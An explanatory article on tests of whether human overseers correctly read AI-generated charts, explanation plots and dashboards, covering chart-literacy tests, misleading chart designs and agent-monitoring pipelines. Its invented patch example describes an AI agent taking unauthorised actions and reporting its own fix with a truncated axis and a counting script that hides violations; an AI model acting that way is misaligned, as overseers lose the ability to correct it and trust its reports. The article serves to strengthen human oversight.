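# Measuring whether people correctly understand AI-generated charts and explanations when they oversee AI

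## What an overseer has to understand, and what a test can show

An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept, reject, correct or stop what an AI system does. Examples include a bank employee who reviews loan applications that a model rejected and an engineer who approves code written by an AI agent, a program that works through a long task on its own. Overseers used to work mostly from the loan file or the code itself, but they now work increasingly from charts, diagrams and explanations, many of which are also AI-generated. Researchers have built tests to find out whether these displays leave their readers correctly informed.

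In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approving AI-written output without understanding it meaningless. That is a little strong, since approval still establishes who is responsible for a failure, but it does nothing to prevent the failure if the approver misunderstood the chart.

### Why overseers read displays

The main reason is the volume of code. By Anthropic's own count in *When AI builds itself*, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not read code as fast as Claude generates it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes review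 as already the bottleneck. Some researchers have nearly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

People who monitor AI agents also see only a small share of the cases directly. In August 2026 Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion decisions by agents working inside the company, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A separate system, which reviews agents' actions afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reached a person. For the other 1,999, that person has to rely on counts and summaries.

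Even a single transcript may be too long to read. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, worked with 3,973 records of agents trying to fix software bugs. The average record ran to 35,664 lines and about three million characters, while the graph their tool draws from a record has about 35 nodes. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who hand research tasks to agents, some of them for more than 19 hours at a stretch. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why, and several had built their own matrices or dependency graphs to make sense of a run. One had asked the agent to draw the history of its session with clickable decision points.

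### The kinds of display

A data chart plots measurements as bars, lines or points. A chart is AI-generated if an AI system handled the data, chose the design or drew it.

A feature-importance plot ranks the inputs to a model by how much each contributed to an output. The plot for a refused loan might show a long bar for income and a short one for length of employment. LIME and SHAP are two standard methods used to calculate these contributions. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP takes the difference between this output and the model's average output and divides it among the inputs.

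A heat map does the same for images by colouring the regions that counted most towards the model's answer. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, two common ways to compute one, both use the network's internal workings.

A reasoning graph shows a language model's recorded thoughts and actions as nodes and their order as arrows. In Graphectory Viewer, a node's colour shows whether the agent was looking for the bug, editing the code or testing the repair. Feature-importance plots, heat maps and reasoning graphs are all visual explanations, displays meant to show why an AI system gave an output or took a step.

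A monitoring dashboard shows several views of a system side by side and follows it over time. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built one for an autonomous research system that ran for more than 417 hours and wrote over 166 papers. One view shows the spread of review scores, another shows weaknesses that recur together, and another helps a scientist find the papers most worth reading in full.

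### Display, data, system, decision

Someone who says "I understand this chart" may mean one of several things. They may understand the display, including what the bars stand for, where the axis starts, and which colour means a high value. They may understand the data behind it, including how many measurements there were, how a person or program counted them, and how large the differences are. Or they may understand how the AI system behaves, including in cases the data do not cover.

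Researchers define understanding differently. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, treats understanding as a person's mental model of how the AI operates. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into stages in which a reader perceives the parts of an explanation, comprehends how they fit together, and interprets them as evidence about the model. Perceiving and comprehending concern the display, while interpreting concerns the system. The scheme has no separate stage for the data behind the display, such as the scores that an explanation method computes for a heat map. A reader can know which pixels scored high and still be wrong about what the model would do with a different picture.

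The patch example, which is invented, illustrates the differences. An AI agent sometimes takes unauthorised actions, such as deleting files outside its own folder. After a patch, the agent analyses its own test runs and reports that the patch cut the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action from 4.8% to 4.2%. The report includes a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at 4%. An overseer must approve or block the release.

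On the chart, the "before" bar rises 0.8 points above the bottom and the "after" bar rises 0.2, so the "after" bar is a quarter as tall. An overseer can name both values correctly, especially if the agent printed them above the bars, and still think the patch removed most of the problem. The actual fall is 0.6 points out of 4.8, or one eighth. If the axis started at zero, the "after" bar would be seven eighths as tall as the "before" bar. Researchers use the term "misleader" for a chart construction choice like this one, which can lead readers to conclusions that the data do not support.

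An overseer can read the data correctly and still misjudge what they show about the agent. Suppose each bar rests on 1,000 test runs, and the agent overstepped in 48 runs before the patch and 42 after it. This is weak evidence that the patch changed the agent's behavior, because a difference of six runs could easily arise by chance. The usual 95% interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test) goes from a fall of 2.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.2. With 20,000 runs per bar, the same percentages would produce identical bars, but the interval would go from a fall of 0.2 points to a fall of 1.0, and the overseer could be fairly sure that the patch had an effect.

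This happens in practice. One researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues found by accident that an agent had set a sample size to 20 when the design called for 2,000. Another had confirmed that the agent followed the agreed plan and only later found an implementation error that affected the result.

Finally, an overseer may judge the system correctly but still make a bad decision. For example, an overseer might know that the patched agent oversteps in about one run in 24 and that nobody has shown an improvement, but approve it because the patch at least seems to do no harm. That might be sensible if the old version is already in service and will stay there otherwise. But one run in 24 could be far too many if approval would put the agent to work for the first time, with access to customers' accounts. The decision depends on how much damage an unauthorised action does and what happens if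 the overseer blocks the release, and the chart shows neither.

### What a comprehension test measures

A comprehension test is a set of questions or tasks with known right answers that a reader can work out only by understanding the display. For the patch chart, one question might be what value the right-hand bar shows (4.2%). A harder question is what fraction the rate fell by (an eighth). An even harder one is how many unauthorised runs to expect if the patched agent ran another 10,000 times under the same conditions. The best estimate is 420, but because it is based on only 1,000 test runs, anything from about 300 to 540 would be unsurprising.

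A test is valid for a decision when its score reflects the understanding that decision needs, so the same test can be valid for one use and not for another. If the agent printed the values above the bars, nearly everyone will get the first of those questions right. Ten questions like it would measure label reading well, but a perfect score on them would be a poor reason to let someone approve a release. A score can also be too low, as when an overseer who understands the chart gets a question wrong because it is oddly worded.

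In a small test, Jyu and colleagues gave five people five search tasks in sets of 25 agent records, with ten minutes for all five tasks, first in a plain command-line viewer and then in a graph tool. Participants got 2 of 25 answers right (8%) with the command-line viewer and 21 of 25 (84%) with the graph tool. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may explain part of the gap, but the gap is probably too large for practice to explain most of it.

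The bigger worry is the tasks, which asked participants to find, for example, a record in which the agent repeated one command at least 20 times, or one with an output longer than 20,000 characters. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may favour visual search. Their paper begins with different questions, such as whether the agent located the bug before it started editing and whether it tested its repair effectively. An overseer needs those answers before accepting the repair, but none of the five tasks required them. The result is decent preliminary evidence that the graphs help people find conspicuous features quickly, but it doesn't show whether they help people judge the agent's work.

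The test in *AgentGUI* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Each of its eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about one agent run using a new interface, and the same number about another run using an existing dashboard. The order was balanced across participants. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, which files it produced, which commands it ran, and how to debug the run. Because both interfaces held the same categories of information, a difference in speed or accuracy is more likely to come from how they present it. But much of the test is still looking things up, and a participant who finds every fact could misjudge whether the run was acceptable.

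Ratings of perceived understanding are not a comprehension test, because there is no right answer to compare them with. Suh and colleagues collected such ratings in the main study of Atlas, a workspace that draws an agent's choices as a branching tree. In that study, 14 researchers reported that the agent's decisions were more transparent to them than in a standard chat workspace. A designer may still learn a lot from such ratings.

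### When the chart is also the evidence

The writer of an ordinary chart-reading test normally has the data and knows which charts, if any, are faulty, but an overseer often has only what the AI supplied. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a study of novices making charts with ChatGPT, points out that the overseer therefore has to check the chart as an AI output while also using it as evidence to check the AI's claims. Looking harder at the chart may not help, since two participants received almost identical line charts with opposite trends, one made from yearly averages and the other from yearly totals.

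Published displays can have the same structure. One graph in Anthropic's account plots the success rate of Claude's coding sessions, which reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. Anthropic discloses in a note beneath the graph that a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. A reader could read the graph's values correctly and still think the engineers had judged the sessions themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but a reader would also need to know how often the model's judgments match the engineers'.

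The dashboard by Pal and Mueller relies on AI at several stages. An AI system wrote the papers, an automated reviewer scored them, and another AI model extracted the weaknesses from the reviews, although people then verified those labels. Pal and Mueller caution that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review. They present the dashboard as a way to direct experts' attention and don't claim that it validates the science.

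Whether a test can detect an overseer's mistake depends on where its answer key comes from. Suppose, in the patch example, that the agent's counting script treated every crashed run as clean, and that ten of the crashed runs after the patch (and none before it) contained an unauthorised action. The true figure after the patch is then 52 runs in 1,000, or 5.2%, which is worse than before. If the testers copied the answer key from the chart, they would mark an overseer's answer of "4.2%" as correct. To detect that the overseer has accepted a false claim, they need to compile the key from the logs without relying on the agent's own count.

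Marking the overseer down would be unfair unless they had some way to discover the error, and access to the logs may not be enough. A random sample of 50 of the 1,000 logs would include at least one of the ten miscounted runs only about 40% of the time. An overseer who thought to ask how the script handled crashes could go straight to the crashed runs and find all ten.

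## Tests of chart reading

Chart-reading tests measure visualization literacy, the ability to read data charts in general. Their designers create both the data and the charts, which makes an answer key easy to compile. Researchers have designed such tests for decades and still use one from 1980. Their methods are the obvious starting point for testing people who oversee AI.

### Building a test

Perhaps the best-known test is VLAT, the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, which Lee, Kim and Kwon published in 2016. It has 53 questions about 12 charts, each of a different type. The types range from line and pie charts to treemaps, which show amounts as the areas of nested rectangles. Each question tests one of eight tasks, such as retrieving a value, finding the highest or lowest value, comparing values, or finding a trend.

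VLAT's line chart shows the price of oil during 2015. One question, "What was the price of a barrel of oil in February 2015?", requires the reader to retrieve a value. Another requires a comparison, asking how far the price fell between April and September, and a third asks for the trend over the second half of the year. People's accuracy depends heavily on the task, even with the same chart. In the original results, as listed in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 95% of people retrieved the value correctly and 98% identified the trend, but 77% got the comparison right and only 56% could give the range of prices over the year.

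Most VLAT questions offer four options, and 16 are true-or-false. Writing the wrong options, or distractors, takes as much care as writing the question. If they are absurd, someone who cannot read the chart will find the right answer by elimination. A distractor that matches a common mistake lets testers see who made that mistake.

Designers then have to find out which questions work. To cut VLAT down to 12 questions, Pandey and Ottley (2023), in *Mini-VLAT*, gave the full test to 199 people and calculated how closely success on each question was related to the total score. They also asked five visualization researchers whether each question was essential for its chart type. The content validity ratio summarizes those votes as (n − N/2) / (N/2), where N is the number of experts and n is the number who voted "essential". Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6, and two votes give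 −0.2.

Pandey and Ottley chose one question per chart type, looking for questions that most of the five experts thought essential and that correlated highly with the total score. These criteria conflicted for the oil chart. The question about the range of prices best separated strong readers from weak ones, with a correlation of 0.59, but only two experts thought it essential. They instead chose the question about February, which had a correlation of 0.43 and three votes. A tryout with 15 volunteers then revealed problems with the wording. Five of them did not know the term "exit polls", so Pandey and Ottley replaced that question with one about Olympic medals. The original question was about US political parties, so party loyalty might also have swayed the answers.

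Mini-VLAT takes just under four minutes, compared with about twelve for the full test. A typical question, about a bubble chart, is "Which city's metro system has the largest number of stations?" Keeping all 12 chart types meant less variety in the tasks. Five of the 12 questions ask for a single value, three ask for the largest or smallest, and only the scatterplot question asks about an overall pattern.

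The test's reliability coefficient, omega, is 0.72, so roughly 72% of the variation in scores reflects consistent differences between people and the rest is noise. That is adequate for comparing groups but poor for judging individuals. In one sample of 30 people, the standard deviation of scores was 2.9 points. This implies a standard error of about 1.5 points (2.9 × √0.28) for any one person, so an overseer who scores 9 is not clearly a better reader than one who scores 7.

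In the same sample, scores on Mini-VLAT and VLAT correlated at 0.75. Pandey and Ottley concluded from this that the short test is at least as valid as the long one. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 30 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

### Charts that mislead

VLAT and Mini-VLAT assume that every chart is sound, and an overseer cannot assume that about a chart from an AI system. Ge, Cui and Kay, in *CALVI* (2023), built a test around misleaders, the construction choices that can lead a chart's readers astray. They use 11:

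- an axis that starts or ends in the wrong place
- an axis that runs upside down
- uneven steps along an axis
- categories or dates out of order
- cherry-picked data
- missing data
- hidden uncertainty
- improper averaging or totalling
- raw totals where the reader needs rates
- titles or notes that contradict the data
- so many marks that they cover one another

The effect of a misleader depends on what the reader is trying to find out. An upside-down axis on a line chart may well fool someone looking for the trend, but not someone looking up the value for a single year. Similarly, the cut-off axis on the patch chart does a lot of harm to an overseer who wants to know how much the patch helped, but none to one who only wants the value of the right-hand bar. Ge and colleagues therefore paired every misleader with a task it could make people get wrong.

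One of their trick items, as they call questions about misleading charts, shows economic output per person in a fictional country. The labels on the vertical axis are evenly spaced, but they go from $10,000 to $20,000 to $30,000 and then to $31,000, $32,000 and $33,000. The reader must say whether output grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008, choosing "true", "false" or "cannot be inferred / inadequate information". The correct answer is "true", because output rose by about $20,000 in the earlier period and about $6,000 in the later one, but a reader misled by the even spacing will choose "false".

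Every trick item has at least one tempting wrong option like this, so the designers can check whether the item works. They divide the share of wrong answers that fell on the tempting option by the share expected from random choice. If a question has three wrong options and one is tempting, random choice would put a third of the wrong answers on it. If 80% land there instead, the ratio is 2.4, and the misleader probably caused the errors.

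Ge and colleagues gave the test to 497 people. Each person answered 15 trick items from a bank of 52, mixed with 15 normal items about sound charts. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (Cui, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one of the normal items, in which people see a map of US states shaded by number of Lego owners and pick which of three states has the most. On average, people got 80% of the normal items right but only 39% of the trick items. The two scores correlated at 0.63, so people who read sound charts well tended to be harder to fool, but reading sound charts and spotting misleading ones are not the same skill.

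After the tryout, the designers removed seven items. Two were so hard that they barely separated strong readers from weak ones, and four did badly both with the five experts and on the check of wrong answers. The seventh was a line chart whose title contradicted the line. Of 141 people, 134 answered from the line, most without noticing the title, so the item could not measure whether a false title misleads people. The remaining 45 items have a reliability (omega) of 0.81.

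Some of the official answers are debatable. In one item, the slices of a pie chart do not match the percentages printed on them, and the reader must say whether a phone brand has more than half the market. The official answer is that nothing can be inferred, though it isn't foolish to trust printed percentages over a badly drawn chart. Only 16 of 124 people chose the official answer, while 86 went by the percentages and 22 by the slices. Ge and colleagues stood by it because few people mentioned the conflict and none of them made a convincing case for a different answer. They kept the item because it separated strong readers from weak ones well and was not too hard.

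They mixed in normal items because people usually meet misleading charts among sound ones, and because a person who realises that every chart is faulty can do well just by avoiding the obvious answer. Cui and colleagues looked for this effect in a study of 59 people and found little of it. Without normal items, 24 of 30 people noticed that some charts were misleading, compared with 19 of 29 when normal items were included. In both groups, most of those who noticed became more careful.

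Another reason to include sound charts in a test for overseers is to identify people who distrust everything, since they would block good releases as readily as bad ones. CALVI cannot identify them because only the trick items count towards its score, so a test for overseers should score both the trick items and the sound charts.

### From answers to a score

A percentage score treats all questions alike, although some are harder than others and some separate strong readers from weak ones better. Item response theory allows for this. It gives the probability P that a particular person answers a particular question correctly:

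P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale where the average is usually about 0 and the standard deviation about 1.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale.
- a is its discrimination, or how steeply P rises with ability.
- c is the chance that someone with almost no ability gets it right, which is about 0.25 for blind guessing among four options.
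- exp is the exponential function.

For an average reader (θ = 0) and a slightly hard question with a = 1.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, −a(θ − b) is 0.6, exp(0.6) is about 1.82, and P = 0.25 + 0.75 / 2.82, or about 0.52. For a very strong reader (θ = 2), P is about 0.89. If a were only 0.45, the lowest value for any trick item in CALVI's tryout, P would be 0.58 for the average reader and 0.75 for the very strong one, so a right answer would be much weaker evidence of ability.

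CALVI uses a simpler model with two parameters, a and b, and no c. The paper writes the model with easiness, which is difficulty with the sign reversed. In that model, the average reader's chance of answering the example question correctly is 1 / 2.82, or about 0.35. Leaving out guessing suits trick items, even in a multiple-choice test, because with c = 0.25 nobody's chance can fall below 25%, and a good misleader pushes people lower than that. In *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations* (2025), Verma and Fan put 230 questions from five tests to 426 people, who did worse than chance on 36 of the questions. About 1% answered the hardest question correctly.

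A cruder way to deal with guessing is to correct the score afterwards with the formula (score − c) / (1 − c), where the score is the proportion of right answers and c is the proportion expected from guessing. On a test with four options per question, 0.25 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes 0.67. Pandey and Ottley get the same result by subtracting a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so 9 right and 3 wrong out of 12 make 8 marks, or 0.67. Unlike the formula, their version does not penalise skipping, so someone who answers 9 questions correctly and skips the other 3 keeps all 9 marks.

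The correction for guessing assumes that people who don't know an answer guess blindly, but many don't on trick questions. Verma and Fan's participants averaged 41% on CALVI's questions, where guessing would yield 28%. The correction lowers their score to about 18%, which implies that they guessed on most of the questions. Many had probably been misled by the charts and believed their wrong answers. The correction also can't identify rapid guesses, which are answers given too quickly for the person to have read the question.

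### Whether the tests measure one ability

Brockbank, Verma and colleagues, in *Evaluating convergence between two data visualization literacy assessments* (2025), gave 1,113 US adults both VLAT and an older 13-question test by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero. The scores correlated at 0.56, so the two tests share about 31% of their variation. The tests are clearly not interchangeable, though the underlying abilities probably overlap more than this, because noise in short tests lowers the correlation.

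If comparing values were a distinct skill, someone who failed one comparison question would tend to fail the others. Brockbank and colleagues used several statistical models to predict which questions each person would miss. The model that grouped questions by task had an average squared error of 9.62, compared with 5.07 for the one that grouped them by chart type. A model that derived its groups from the data had an error of 0.93 with only four groups. Scatterplots and bubble charts seem to belong together in one group, but nobody knows what the questions in each of the other three have in common. So there would be little basis for telling an overseer that she is strong on trends and weak on comparisons.

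Verma and Fan reached a similar conclusion about difficulty. In their data, chart type, task and source test together explained 13% of the variation in performance, or 16% when they let the effect of the task differ between tests. The measurements were consistent enough that a perfect model could have explained about 91%. Most of what makes a question hard must therefore lie in the details of the particular question and chart.

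*Testing the Test* (Öney, Abdelaal and colleagues, 2024) gave Mini-VLAT to 13 people with degrees in architecture, and only one answered the stacked bar chart question correctly. That question takes several steps, such as matching colours to labels, and the test allows 25 seconds for it. Another question asks whether unemployment was higher in Washington than in Wisconsin. Most participants understood both the question and the map but spent most of their time looking for the two states, so the question tests knowledge of US geography as much as map reading.

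The architects then used a visualization tool, and those who had done well on Mini-VLAT did not seem to do any better with it. This was an informal observation in a small group, but it suggests that a literacy score may not predict performance at work. Even test designers can disagree about how to read a chart, as two CALVI authors did when they interpreted stacked bars differently while writing the test's questions.

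Adaptive tests solve the narrower problem of length. Cui and colleagues' versions of VLAT and CALVI start with an estimate of average ability, pick the question that would give the most information about someone at that level, update the estimate after the answer, and repeat. In the two-parameter model, the information from a question is a²P(1 − P), where P is the person's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question distinguishes between levels of ability. For a given a, information is highest when P is 50%, and only about a fifth as high when P is 95%. This method shortens VLAT from 53 questions to 27 and CALVI from 30 to 15, of which 11 are trick items.

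Scores on the adaptive versions correlated with scores on the originals at 0.81 for VLAT and 0.66 for CALVI. When people retook the tests a week later, agreement between their two attempts was 0.98 for both tests, where 1 is perfect. That figure comes from a model that removes measurement error. Without this adjustment, agreement for CALVI was 0.77, which is closer to what an employer would see when retesting staff.

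### Testing understanding of one chart

All these scores describe the reader. An employer could use one to decide who needs training before they oversee anything, but a high score does not show that an overseer understood a particular chart from a particular AI system. Even the very strong reader in the worked example would get that question wrong about 11% of the time. If her errors are independent, she would get three such questions all right only about 71% of the time.

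General tests also leave out much of what an overseer has to know. Ge and colleagues set their questions in fictional places so that background knowledge would not help. They excluded false claims about causes, because judging those takes knowledge of the subject, and they used only faults that a reader can see. AI-made charts can also have faults in their data that a reader cannot see. Even for the visible fault in the patch chart, CALVI would be a weak test, because its items about badly chosen axis ranges were among the worst at separating strong readers from weak ones.

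The remedy is to ask about the chart itself. For the patch chart, which showed unauthorised actions falling from 4.8% to 4.2% of runs, three questions would cover the display, the data and the system:

1. By about how much did the patch reduce the rate of unauthorised actions? The options are an eighth, a half, three quarters, and "cannot be inferred". The answer is an eighth, and an overseer who went by the heights of the bars will say three quarters.
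2. Each bar rests on 1,000 runs. If the patch did nothing, how often would a gap at least this large, in either direction, appear by chance? The options are about half the time, about one time in 20, almost never, and "cannot be inferred". The answer is about half the time. An overseer who takes any visible gap as proof will say almost never.
3. The test runs used only sample files, but in service the agent will work on customers' accounts. In how many of its first 10,000 runs there will it take an unauthorised action? The options are about 420, about 480, about 4,200, and "cannot be inferred". Here nothing can be inferred, because the new conditions could change how the agent behaves. An overseer who treats 4.2% as a fixed property of the agent will say 420.

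Someone guessing at random would get all three questions right one time in 64, and someone who always answers "cannot be inferred" would get only one right. A person who gets all three right has probably understood what the chart shows and what cannot be inferred from it.

One weakness of these questions, compared with CALVI's, is that nobody has tried them out. CALVI's designers collected about 140 answers to each trick item before estimating its difficulty. An AI system may draw a new chart for every decision and show it to only one overseer, so testers would have no large group to try the questions on. They could at least try them on a few colleagues who have studied the raw data, and rewrite any question those colleagues get wrong.

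### AI models as test-takers

Researchers could also try out questions quickly by giving them to AI models instead of people. Seto and colleagues are interested in using models to evaluate charts because human evaluation is expensive. According to *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026), VLAT has also become the main test for AI models that read images. It uses real data, so a model might know the price of oil without looking at the chart. One group of researchers therefore replaced the data with random values, and Seto and colleagues wrote new questions and drew new charts.

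In the study, each model answered all 53 questions 120 times with the options in varying order. Claude Opus 4.5 got 79.94% right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.12% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.68%. Claude scored higher than the general public originally did on 40 of the 53 questions, and the other two models each did so on 47.

High scores do not make the models good stand-ins for people, though, because a stand-in should find the same questions difficult that people do. On the stacked bar chart, 38% of people could retrieve a value, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 100% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. When asked for the range of values in a bar chart, 54% of people answered correctly, compared with 5% for Claude and 100% for the other two models. Small changes in the instructions also affected scores. When Seto and colleagues added one worked example to each question, Claude's overall score fell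 to 57%.

The models were weaker on misleading charts. Seto and colleagues asked them to list anything misleading in a mix of misleading and sound charts. All three did poorly, though Claude did best. Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, found a similar gap when they gave GPT-5 questions that an older model had failed. GPT-5 got nearly 80% of the VLAT questions right but did poorly on those from CALVI. Models released since these studies may well do better. If so, they could help catch a faulty chart before an overseer sees it, but they could not be used to estimate how many people a cut-off axis would mislead.

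## How AI-generated charts and explanation plots are misread

People misread a chart or explanation plot when they draw a conclusion from it that the underlying data or system does not support. They may misunderstand an accurate chart or correctly read an inaccurate one. A test of overseers has to distinguish these problems, because training in chart reading helps with the first but does little about the second, which requires a better chart.

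### Four cases

A display may or may not be faithful to the data, and a reader may or may not read it as drawn. The patch chart, with its reported fall from 4.8% to 4.2%, can illustrate all four combinations. For now, we assume that its axis starts at zero, so any fault in the chart lies in the numbers.

- The chart is faithful and the overseer reads it as drawn. The logs show 4.2% after the patch, she says 4.2%, and she is right.
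- The chart is faithful but the overseer misreads it. She mixes up the two bars and thinks the rate rose from 4.2% to 4.8%.
- The chart is unfaithful and the overseer reads it as drawn. The agent's script counted crashed runs as clean, and the true rate after the patch is 5.2%. She says 4.2%. She has made no error in reading the chart, but what she believes is false.
- The chart is unfaithful and the overseer does not read it as drawn. If she suspects the script and checks the crashed runs, she will say 5.2%. If she just mixes up the bars, she will conclude that the patch made things worse, which happens to be true.

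Suppose testers ask what share of runs after the patch had an unauthorised action, and mark the answers against either the chart or the logs.

| What the logs show | Overseer's answer | Key copied from the chart | Key compiled from the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 4.2% | right | right |
| 4.2% | 4.8% | wrong | wrong |
| 5.2% | 4.2% | right | wrong |
| 5.2% | 5.2% | wrong | right |

An answer key copied from the chart agrees with one taken from the data as long as the chart is faithful. If the chart is false, scoring with the copied key passes the overseer who believed the chart and fails the one who caught the error. The key therefore has to come from the data or, for questions about what the AI system does, from the system's behaviour. The wording of the question also matters. The overseer who mixed up the bars would get "Did the patch help?" right by luck, but would get a question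 about the rate wrong.

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 3,000 questions about misleading charts for testing AI models, and each is stored with its source data and drawing code. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) uses two other tests, CHARTOM and CALVI. CHARTOM pairs every question with two charts of the same data, one sound and one misleading. People got 89% right with the sound charts and 49% with the misleading ones. Because the question and the data stay the same, the drawing probably causes most of the 40-point gap. CALVI's gap is about as large, but its items with misleading charts ask different questions from its normal items, so the questions could account for some of the gap.

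Researchers can detect a misleading drawing without an answer key. In an older experiment that Tonglet and colleagues reused, people looked at either a properly drawn chart or a misleading one of the same data and rated what they saw from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). If the ratings differ between the two charts, the drawing has influenced them. This method would miss the fault in the agent's script, however, because both charts would contain the same wrong number.

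A chart's bars can also contradict its numbers, as happened when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream in August 2025. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) describes a chart about deception in which the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. The news report *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing* identifies 50.0 as GPT-5's rate of "coding deception" and 47.4 as that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In another chart, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were equally tall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to a "mega chart screwup". OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT had made the charts, so a person may have drawn them.

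Readers who went by the bars would think GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, although the labels gave it a slightly higher rate. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported that the graphs made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was. That follows if the bar was wrong, but if the label was wrong, the bar may have been about right. Because the chart doesn't show which was wrong, a tester would have to look up the evaluation results before writing a question about it.

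### How much a drawing exaggerates

The agent drew the patch chart with an axis that starts at 4%, which exaggerates the fall even if the numbers are right. The lie factor measures this kind of distortion. *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025) credits the idea to Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on graphics.

lie factor = relative change in the drawing / relative change in the data

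On the patch chart, the rate falls by 12.5% and the bar shrinks by 75%, so the lie factor is 75 / 12.5 = 6. A bar chart whose axis starts at zero has a lie factor of 1.

For bars on a cut-off axis, the formula simplifies to a / (a − s), where a is the first value and s is the point where the axis starts. Here that gives 4.8 / (4.8 − 4) = 6. The formula doesn't include the second value, so this axis would exaggerate any improvement that fits on it by the same factor. Starting the axis at 3% would reduce the factor to 2.7, and starting it at 2% would reduce it to 1.7.

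The lie factor also depends on which bar is the baseline. A reader who wants to know how much worse the old version was starts from the short bar. The drawing then shows a rise of 300%, while the data show a rise of 14.3%, so the lie factor is 21. Anyone who quotes a lie factor should therefore state the baseline.

Lie factors can also be below 1. The two equally tall bars at the GPT-5 launch have a factor of 0, because they show a rise from 30.8% to 69.1% as no change. If a chart shows a rise as a fall, the factor is negative. This would be true of the patch chart if the agent's script miscounted the crashed runs. The true rate would then have risen from 4.8% to 5.2%, or by 8.3%, and the lie factor would be −75 / 8.3, or about −9. Someone who computed it from the agent's table would get 6. The "data" in the formula therefore have to come from the logs, for the same reason that the answer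 key does.

Some charts mislead even though their lie factor is 1, meaning that they draw the data in proportion. Chen and colleagues recount that in 2020 Georgia's public health department published a bar chart of COVID-19 cases in five counties with the bars sorted from highest to lowest instead of by date. Every bar had the correct height, but their order suggested that cases were falling.

The lie factor describes how a chart is drawn, so it cannot predict how many readers will misread the chart. That has to be tested with people. In CHARTOM, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly when the misleading element was the area of a shape, but only 16.1% when the chart had two different vertical axes.

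### Charts that novices made with ChatGPT

Lee and colleagues studied the charts that novices made with ChatGPT and what the novices concluded from them. The 20 participants were aged 18 to 30, and 14 were students. None had training or work experience in data science, visualization or graphic design. Each received a dataset about films or cars and did three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres tend to perform better. They asked for charts in their own words until they were satisfied, then wrote down three to five insights per task. Three researchers with experience in visualization design reviewed all 60 sessions and agreed on the faults in each chart.

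The researchers judged 22 of ChatGPT's 178 charts unusable, meaning they could not be interpreted, and another 20 less usable, so nearly a quarter had serious problems. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each. The most common were missing units (70), labels that did not suit the data (68, for example scientific notation for sums of money), and truncated axes (50). Some of the truncated axes may be harmless, since scatterplot axes do not need to start at zero, but the fault in the patch chart is clearly a common one.

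The participants wrote three to five insights for each of 60 tasks, and 11 of these insights (roughly 4 to 6%) were factually wrong. They had reached all 11 themselves rather than copying them from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts that the researchers had marked as unusable, less usable, cluttered or poorly designed.

The fact that ten of the 11 false insights came from flawed charts is weaker evidence than it seems that bad charts cause false conclusions. The charts averaged nearly two flaws each, so most of the correct insights probably came from flawed charts too. If nine out of ten correct insights did, the rate would be about the same for correct and false insights. A better test would give some people the flawed charts and others repaired versions of the same charts, as CHARTOM does with its pairs.

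It is more worrying that participants rarely checked the data. In 60 sessions, Lee and colleagues found three attempts to verify it, mostly requests for ChatGPT's equations or for how it had combined the figures. Even these participants relied on ChatGPT's account of its own work. ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or less usable charts as a problem. In 30 cases it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional, and in the other 12 it did not mention the fault. Participants who noticed clutter and tried to remove it failed in 11 of 16 attempts.

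Participants who took more control did not reliably get better charts. In 37 of the sessions, participants specified the chart's design or questioned ChatGPT's output at least once, and their charts had 1.59 flaws on average. In the other 23, they left those decisions to ChatGPT, and the average was 1.33. This difference could be due to chance. All the unusable charts came from the 37 sessions where participants took more control, often because they had asked for something that could not work and ChatGPT went ahead anyway.

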